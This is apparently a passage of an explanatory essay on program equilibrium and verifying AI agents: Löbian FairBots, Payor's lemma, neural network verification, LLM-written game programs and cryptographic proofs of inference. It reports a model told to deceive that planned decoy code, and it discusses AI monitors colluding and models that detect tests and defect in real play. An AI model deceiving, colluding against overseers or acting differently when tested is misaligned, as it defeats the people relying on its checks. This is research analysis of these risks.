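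A good search order helps only when there is a proof to find. Against DefectBot, a grounded FairBot needs at most one short simulation, while FairBot(k) still has to check every string within its budget. FairBot(k) could avoid this by first running its opponent for a fixed number of steps and defecting if the opponent returns D. This would fit its usual rule, because a sound system has no proof that such an opponent cooperates. If two of these FairBots played each other, both preliminary runs would reach the step limit without an answer, because the simulated opponent would begin with a preliminary run of the same length. S can prove this, so the Löbian argument should still apply to the search that follows.

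Agents can cooperate without using the same method. In the interview, Oesterheld described a match between a grounded FairBot and CIMCIC, the program that cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. The implication is easy to prove because a grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC's action. CIMCIC therefore cooperates, and so does the grounded FairBot. But the grounded FairBot has to run CIMCIC's proof search to copy its action, so a badly ordered search makes both programs slow.

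### Payor's lemma

Agents can also make the proof itself simpler by searching for a different statement. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, presents a method based on a lemma by James Payor:

> If S proves □(□x → x) → x, then S proves x.

Let x mean "everyone in the group cooperates". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023), □x → x expresses that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma's hypothesis is then that the group cooperates if it can verify its own trustworthiness. The proof has six steps, each of which is a statement that S proves:

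1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, then anything implies it.
2. □x → □(□x → x). A proof of x, together with step 1, gives a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the hypothesis.
4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because step 4 has a proof and S can confirm it.
6. x, from steps 3 and 5.

To use the lemma, each agent cooperates if it finds a proof of □x → x. If such a proof exists, they all cooperate, which makes x true. S can prove this from their source code, so the lemma's hypothesis holds and everyone cooperates. The agents can use different proof systems that extend Peano Arithmetic, in which case □x means all those systems prove x.

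The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence Ψ, and S must prove that if Ψ is provable, it is provably provable. Payor's proof needs neither. The circularity is in the agents' code instead, since each agent searches for a proof of a statement about a group that includes itself.

With no limit on proof length, these agents make the same moves as agents that search directly for a proof of x, because by Löb's theorem, S proves □x → x only if it proves x. The same fact makes them unexploitable, since they cooperate only if x is provable and therefore true. Payor's lemma simplifies the argument that they cooperate, but the argument that they are unexploitable still uses Löb's theorem.

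In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski (2025) calls □x "belief" and □(□x → x) "trust". Löb's theorem derives belief from trust, while Payor's lemma derives it from a proof that trust implies x.

A commenter on Critch's post proved the lemma using possible worlds. Suppose the hypothesis holds everywhere but x fails at some world u. Then □(□x → x) also fails at u, so □x holds and x fails at some world v accessible from u. For the same reason, x fails at some world accessible from v. But □x holds at v, so x holds at every world accessible from v, which is a contradiction.

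This argument goes only two worlds deep. A similar argument for two ordinary FairBots goes four worlds deep and uses Ψ as an extra premise. Unlike GL, Payor's lemma doesn't require chains of worlds to end. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) notes that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, a broad family that includes K, S4 and GL.

### Are the proofs really shorter?

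Critch estimates that the new argument is roughly three times more efficient, taking about 6 lines of logic instead of about 18. The longer count includes a proof of Löb's theorem, which agents could keep in a shared library. Both counts are in lines of modal logic, so they don't measure how many symbols the agents need in S.

To count symbols, we have to limit the proof length in each box. Suppose an agent searches for a proof, at most m symbols long, that □_k x → x. Step 2 adds a few lines to a k-symbol proof, so m has to be slightly larger than k. In the discussion of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch outlined a bounded lemma of this form, with a larger limit on the outer box than on the inner one, but had not yet worked out the details.

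This design could save a lot of computation, because the agents need to find only the proof of step 4. That proof uses the agents' source code and the fact that adding lines to a proof gives another proof. It doesn't require S to confirm a long proof, a requirement that could make the Löbian proof impractically large.

The limits can also make the agent cooperate with DefectBot, which the unbounded version avoids. Against DefectBot, x is false and has no proof, so □_k x → x is true. S can prove this by showing that the search for a k-symbol proof of x fails. If m is large enough to allow this proof, the agent finds it and cooperates. To prevent this, m must be smaller than the length of the shortest such proof, but it must also exceed k by a few lines. Whether both conditions can hold depends on the same open question about proofs of Con(k) that leaves PrudentBot's matches unsettled.

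Another commenter proposed avoiding this problem with a larger inner limit. The agent looks for a proof of i symbols that its opponent cooperates if the agent's own cooperation has a proof of slightly more than i symbols. If the agent finds this proof, it cooperates, and S can prove this by checking the proof the agent found. If the inner limit leaves room for that check, the condition is met and the opponent must cooperate too.

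The commenter allowed only a constant number of extra symbols for the confirmation. The best bound from Duclaux and colleagues is a polynomial of degree 16, so the inner limit may need to be far larger. With a larger limit, two such agents should still cooperate, and the proof they find should contain no confirmation of another proof. If that proof had a million symbols, each agent's budget might have to be about 10^96, but the agents would only have to store and read the proof itself. An ordinary FairBot might have to read a proof of 10^96 symbols. Nobody appears to have published a full proof for either bounded design, so this reduction in reading and storage remains a conjecture.

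### Cooperating on a probability

Critch and colleagues also describe a probabilistic FairBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. With large enough proof-search budgets, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. For q = 0.95, these probabilities are 90% and 90.25%.

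Two copies each earn 1 + q points on average, or 1.95 when q = 0.95. A player who cooperates less often than q earns at most 1, because the other program finds no proof and defects. A player who cooperates more often gives up points without changing the other's behaviour. The program can therefore work with opponents that behave randomly, but it still needs a complete proof in S, even though the statement it proves is about a probability.

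An agent that hasn't found a proof could instead act on how likely it thinks cooperation is. The original Löbian argument does not carry over, because Löb's theorem fails in theories that assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities. Payor's lemma might still work because it relies on fewer assumptions. The 2023 post on probabilistic logic argues for a probabilistic version of the lemma, though its author added a caveat endorsing only some of the core intuitions. In May 2026, LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* still described a probabilistic version only as a possibility.

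Levine suggests logical induction as a way for agents to form these beliefs. A logical inductor assigns every mathematical sentence a probability each day, while a separate process slowly proves more theorems. The probabilities must be such that, if shares in the sentences traded at those values, no trader who computes in polynomial time could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent could use the probability of "my opponent cooperates" as its confidence before anyone finds a proof.

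Confidence of this kind does not by itself lead to cooperation. If two agents each cooperate only when they think the other probably will, their beliefs are consistent with either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection for FairBots with large enough budgets, but *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* explains that researchers lost this advantage when they moved from proofs to logical inductors. The post proposes NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one it predicts for its opponent. If two NicerBots each add 0.05 and predict each other correctly, their probabilities of cooperating cannot settle below 1, because each would have to be higher than the other. The post describes the proposal as very hand-wavy.

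Logical induction is also far too slow to use in practice. The known algorithm finds each day's prices by brute-force search, and the computation required grows rapidly as it considers more traders and sentences. Its guarantees apply in the long run and don't limit how long the price of a particular sentence can take to become accurate. An agent in a one-shot game may have to act while the price is still badly wrong.

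## What can be verified when the agents are neural networks?

Every proof about FairBot starts from a few readable lines of source code, which show that it cooperates if its proof search succeeds. A neural network has source code too, but that code is much the same for every network of a given design. It multiplies the inputs by a set of numbers, applies a simple function to the results, and repeats the process on the output. A cooperative network and a treacherous one of the same design differ only in these numbers, called weights, which are set automatically during training. A large language model can have a trillion weights, and there may be no small group of them that corresponds to "if a proof exists, return C".

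Anyone who has a network's weights can easily establish what it does on one fixed input by running it. But for the Löbian argument, a network taking FairBot's place would have to cooperate whenever it received a valid proof that its opponent cooperates, and someone would have to prove that it does so for every valid proof within the budget, including proofs nobody has written yet. That claim covers an enormous number of inputs, and it could be true of some set of weights without having a short explanation.

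### Why small networks can be hard to verify

Most research on verifying networks concerns rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. A typical property to verify is that the network's output stays below some limit for every input in a given range. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether any input violates such a property is NP-complete. A network that checks the clauses of a 3-SAT formula shows where the difficulty comes from:

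1. Give the network one input x, between 0 and 1, for each variable in the formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not x" is 1 − x.
2. For each clause, add up its three alternatives and cap the sum s at 1. One ReLU can do this, because the capped sum equals 1 − ReLU(1 − s).
3. For each variable, compute the distance between x and 1/2, which takes two ReLUs. The distance reaches its maximum of 1/2 only if x is exactly 0 or 1.
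4. Add up all these results. With n variables and m clauses, the output reaches m + n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause has a true alternative.

The output therefore stays below m + n/2 for all inputs exactly when the formula has no solution. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,600 clauses needs only 6,600 ReLUs, a very small network by modern standards. As with proof search, one answer is easier to check than the other. A single bad input shows that a property fails, but showing that it holds requires ruling out every input in the range.

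### What the verification tools can handle

Verification tools usually begin by computing a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. If the output's range stays within the limit set by the property, the property holds. If the range is too wide to tell, the tool splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a particular ReLU is active, and tries again. Each split can double the number of cases.

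*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual contest between these tools. Thirteen tools competed on up to 3,618 problems, and the networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters (weights and similar learned numbers). A tool can run out of time on any of these networks, so they were not necessarily all verified. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, had 18 problems with an average time limit of 20 minutes each.

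The properties being checked are also modest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the VGGNet16 problems, which test whether small changes to an image can make the network misclassify it. Some allow changes to only one pixel, and others to all 150,528 pixel values. Even a complete proof therefore covers only images very similar to one original image.

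Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks. The contest's benchmark for transformer image classifiers has two networks, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Kaulen and colleagues report that its designers cut them down to two or three layers to make verification possible. Kimi K2, a language model that has played open-source games, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 13 million times as many as the larger of the two.

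The tools are improving, and AI now helps write them. The runner-up in 2026 was a verifier that two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Another tool can also use a statistical method that works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods assume exact real-number arithmetic, while an actual network rounds its results at every step. If a tool proves that the idealised network satisfies a property by a small margin, the actual network could still violate it. FairBot's protection against exploitation assumes that the opponent runs exactly the code it displayed, so a proof about an opponent's network would have to cover the rounded computation on the opponent's hardware.

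### Language models that write programs

A model can take part in an open-source game without exposing its weights by writing a short program to play for it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models read and write such programs.

In the reading test, researchers asked twelve models whether each of 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering 88% correctly after the researchers removed comments and replaced informative class names. When they also replaced almost all other names with meaningless strings, its accuracy fell only to 84%, so it was evidently following the logic of the code. Models did worse on strategies that make random choices.

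An accuracy of 88% leaves about 29 of the 239 programs misjudged, and an opponent who can choose which program to submit would look for one of those. The question was also narrow. The benchmark's correct answers came from running each program for ten rounds, which takes less computation than asking a language model and is always accurate for programs without randomness. Reading code is more useful where running it doesn't help, as when two programs would simulate each other forever, but the benchmark doesn't test such cases. The models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably score higher.

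In the main experiment, two copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and in the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players on a small grid score by collecting coins but hurt the other player by taking coins of that player's colour. Each pairing had ten runs of ten stages. At every stage, each model received its opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a new strategy in words, and turned it into Python. The new programs then played the game, and each could read the other's current source code while playing.

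Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each model one of three goals, which were to maximise its score, to do so cooperatively and without deception, or to do so using deception where it helped. The deceptive models did not score much better than their opponents. The cooperative models lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types. The researchers used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. The plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

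These results are given as payoffs, without cooperation rates, but a smaller experiment does include a rate. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 each independently wrote a program meant to cooperate with programs similar to itself. Over ten runs of a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. The instructions suggested ways to compare source code and recommended cooperation at the start, so the rate doesn't show what the models would choose unprompted.

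These results are not strong evidence about cooperation through verification. In a game of many rounds, a player can reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code. The models learned to do this, and their programs relied on the opponent's source code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, converging on variants of tit for tat. A one-shot game has no history to respond to, so the programs would have to rely on the code.

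### A verified program and an unverified model

In one Coin Game run, a model with the deceptive goal planned to hide that its program would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It planned to add a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, give the real functions bland names, and never mention looking ahead. The finished program had no decoy, and anyone who follows the code can see the search. Names and decoys might fool a hurried reader, but they don't affect a formal proof, which depends only on what the code does.

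A program that a model submits is therefore much easier to verify than the model itself. The program may be 50 lines of Python, and AI provers can already prove many facts about code of that size. If the program alone decides the move and nobody can replace it, the other player doesn't need to know anything about the weights of the model that wrote it.

The guarantee covers only one program in one game, and the model may submit a different program next time, as Kimi K2 did at every stage. It also no longer holds if the program calls a model to choose its move, because the move then depends on the model's weights. Many real tasks would require such a call, because a short program can play C or D but can't negotiate a contract or write software. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not try to prove anything about the programs in their experiments, and they leave open whether code from language models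 can meet machine-checked safety requirements.

### Acting on a belief about the opponent

An agent usually has only partial information about a neural network it faces. It might know the model's developer, see some test results, or read the model's written reasoning. Evidence from late 2026 shows that this reasoning is an incomplete record of how models reach their answers. Duclaux and colleagues study partial information by giving each program a belief in place of its opponent's source code. The belief is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each.

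Their version of FairBot searches for a proof that each candidate on the list would cooperate with it. It adds up the probabilities of the candidates for which it finds one, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed threshold, called its caution. Suppose the belief gives 50% to FairBot, 30% to CooperateBot and 20% to DefectBot. The search succeeds for the first two, for a total of 80%, so the program cooperates if its caution is 80% and defects if it is 90%.

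Unlike the original FairBot, this program can be exploited, because its actual opponent may be the DefectBot to which it assigned only 20% probability. Each proof is also about what a candidate would do if it knew for certain whom it was playing, but the real opponent acts on a belief of its own.

Partial information is worthless for cooperation if players can change their behaviour without changing what the opponent sees. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program the player submits and whatever belief it receives, some other program looks the same to the opponent and plays any action the player wants. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the possible outcomes are those of the ordinary game. The argument is short:

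1. Take any pair of programs in equilibrium, and suppose that player 1 would do better with a different action, given what player 2 does.
2. Player 1 can switch to a program that takes the better action and looks the same to player 2.
3. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move, and player 1 gains.
4. The original pair was therefore not in equilibrium. In any real equilibrium, each player's action must already be the best reply to the other's.

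In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. The theorem covers equilibria in which each player submits one program rather than choosing randomly among several.

In black-box testing, an agent sees only how its opponent behaves on a set of test inputs. The opponent's owner can therefore substitute a model that behaves identically on the tests but defects in the actual game. Tests deter this only if the model can't distinguish them from the actual game.

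### How much transparency is enough?

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much information cooperation requires, using their library of eight programs. They define transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. It ranges from 0, when the signal carries no information, to 1, when it identifies the opponent exactly. If all eight programs are equally likely, the uncertainty is three bits, since three yes-or-no questions can single out one of eight. At a transparency of 0.48, the signal removes about 1.4 bits, which leaves about as much uncertainty as there would be among three equally likely programs.

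The beliefs give more probability to programs that resemble the real opponent, and the researchers measured resemblance in two ways. The behavioural measure counts the opponents in the library against which two programs act differently. FairBot and CooperateBot, for instance, act differently against five of the eight. The syntactic measure compares the structure of the programs' source code. The table shows the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

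| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 1, cooperation requires complete transparency, because any weaker signal leaves some probability on every program in the library, including DefectBot, so the total never reaches 1.

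Duclaux and colleagues treat these thresholds mainly as limits to stay below, because they are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. Cooperation between such systems would amount to collusion against the people relying on them.

The numbers apply only to this library. A transparency of 0.48 leaves about three candidates out of eight, but would leave about 1,300 out of a million. The results also assume failure certificates do not fit within the proof budget. If they do fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold at the higher levels of caution.

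How the beliefs are built also matters. A program's distance from itself is zero and its distance from each of the other seven is greater, so the real opponent is always the most likely candidate on the list. A program that assumed it was facing the most likely candidate would be right at any transparency above 0. The thresholds depend on the fact that the library contains no such program.

Knowing the opponent's identity also helps the programs only because they can work out how each member of the library behaves. An agent could know exactly which neural network it was facing and still not know whether that network would cooperate.

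### Players described by numbers

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, ICML 2026) replaces programs with adjustable numbers, which is closer to how networks learn. In its simplest model, each player chooses a number θ and cooperates with probability σ(θ + γθ′), where θ′ is the other player's number and σ is a standard S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ sets how strongly each player responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, neither player responds, as in the ordinary game.

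Both players then repeatedly adjust their own number in whichever direction raises their own score. If they start near the point where each cooperates half the time, they move towards cooperation when γ exceeds a threshold. With the payoffs used earlier (3, 2, 1 and 0), the threshold is 1/2. Raising your own probability of cooperating by one percentage point lowers your score by 0.01 points on average. It also raises the other player's probability by γ percentage points, and each of those adds 0.02 points to your score, so you gain overall if 2γ is more than 1. For the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Todorov and colleagues use, the threshold is 3/7.

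Players can learn to cooperate without reaching an equilibrium. At γ = 0.7, above the threshold of 3/7, they can reach almost full cooperation, with both numbers at their upper limit of 5. A player who then jumped from 5 to −5 would cooperate only 18% of the time, while the other would still cooperate 82% of the time, and the player who jumped would score about 3.9 instead of 3. Players who make only small adjustments never discover this gain. At γ = 1.5, the same jump would make the other player defect most of the time, and full cooperation is an equilibrium.

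A second version adds a small neural network to the formula. Near the starting point, the important factor is then how strongly a player responds to the other's number, relative to its own. When the players also had to learn this response, they reliably learned to cooperate only if they started out responding strongly to each other, and they often failed if they started with no response.

In the simplest model, γ is fixed in advance, so the players can't choose whether to respond to each other. The model assumes that each player's behaviour depends on the other's, which is the hard part to establish in an open-source game. It also gives both players full access to each other's numbers. The model is therefore more informative about how training could lead transparent agents to cooperate than about how they could verify each other.

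### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Cryptography can establish one fact about a network of realistic size, namely that a particular model produced a particular output. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model's owner publishes a commitment, a short string that acts as a fingerprint of the weights. Finding different weights that fit the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible.
2. The owner runs the model on an input and announces the output.
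3. The owner also expresses the whole computation as a system of equations and produces a short proof that weights matching the fingerprint satisfy them.
4. Anyone can check the proof far faster than they could run the model, and without seeing the weights.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. The pass itself takes about a second or less on similar hardware, so proving it took roughly a thousand times as much work. Proving a pass through a model of that size probably takes less computation now, but models have also grown.

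Such a proof covers one input and doesn't show what the model would do with another. This matters even in a game that the agents play only once. Suppose A proves that its model, when shown B's code, outputs C. B now knows that A will cooperate, and can earn 3 by defecting instead of 2 by cooperating. A needs B to believe that A would have defected against a defector, which is a claim about other inputs. A could prove its model's outputs against 1,000 different opponents, but B could still submit a program that isn't among them.

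Proofs of inference are more useful for confirming that an agent runs the model it claims to. If an evaluator has tested a model and published its fingerprint, an opponent can check that the same weights produced the move in the game. The owner can't secretly substitute another model after the tests, though the tested model may still behave differently on inputs the evaluator never tried.
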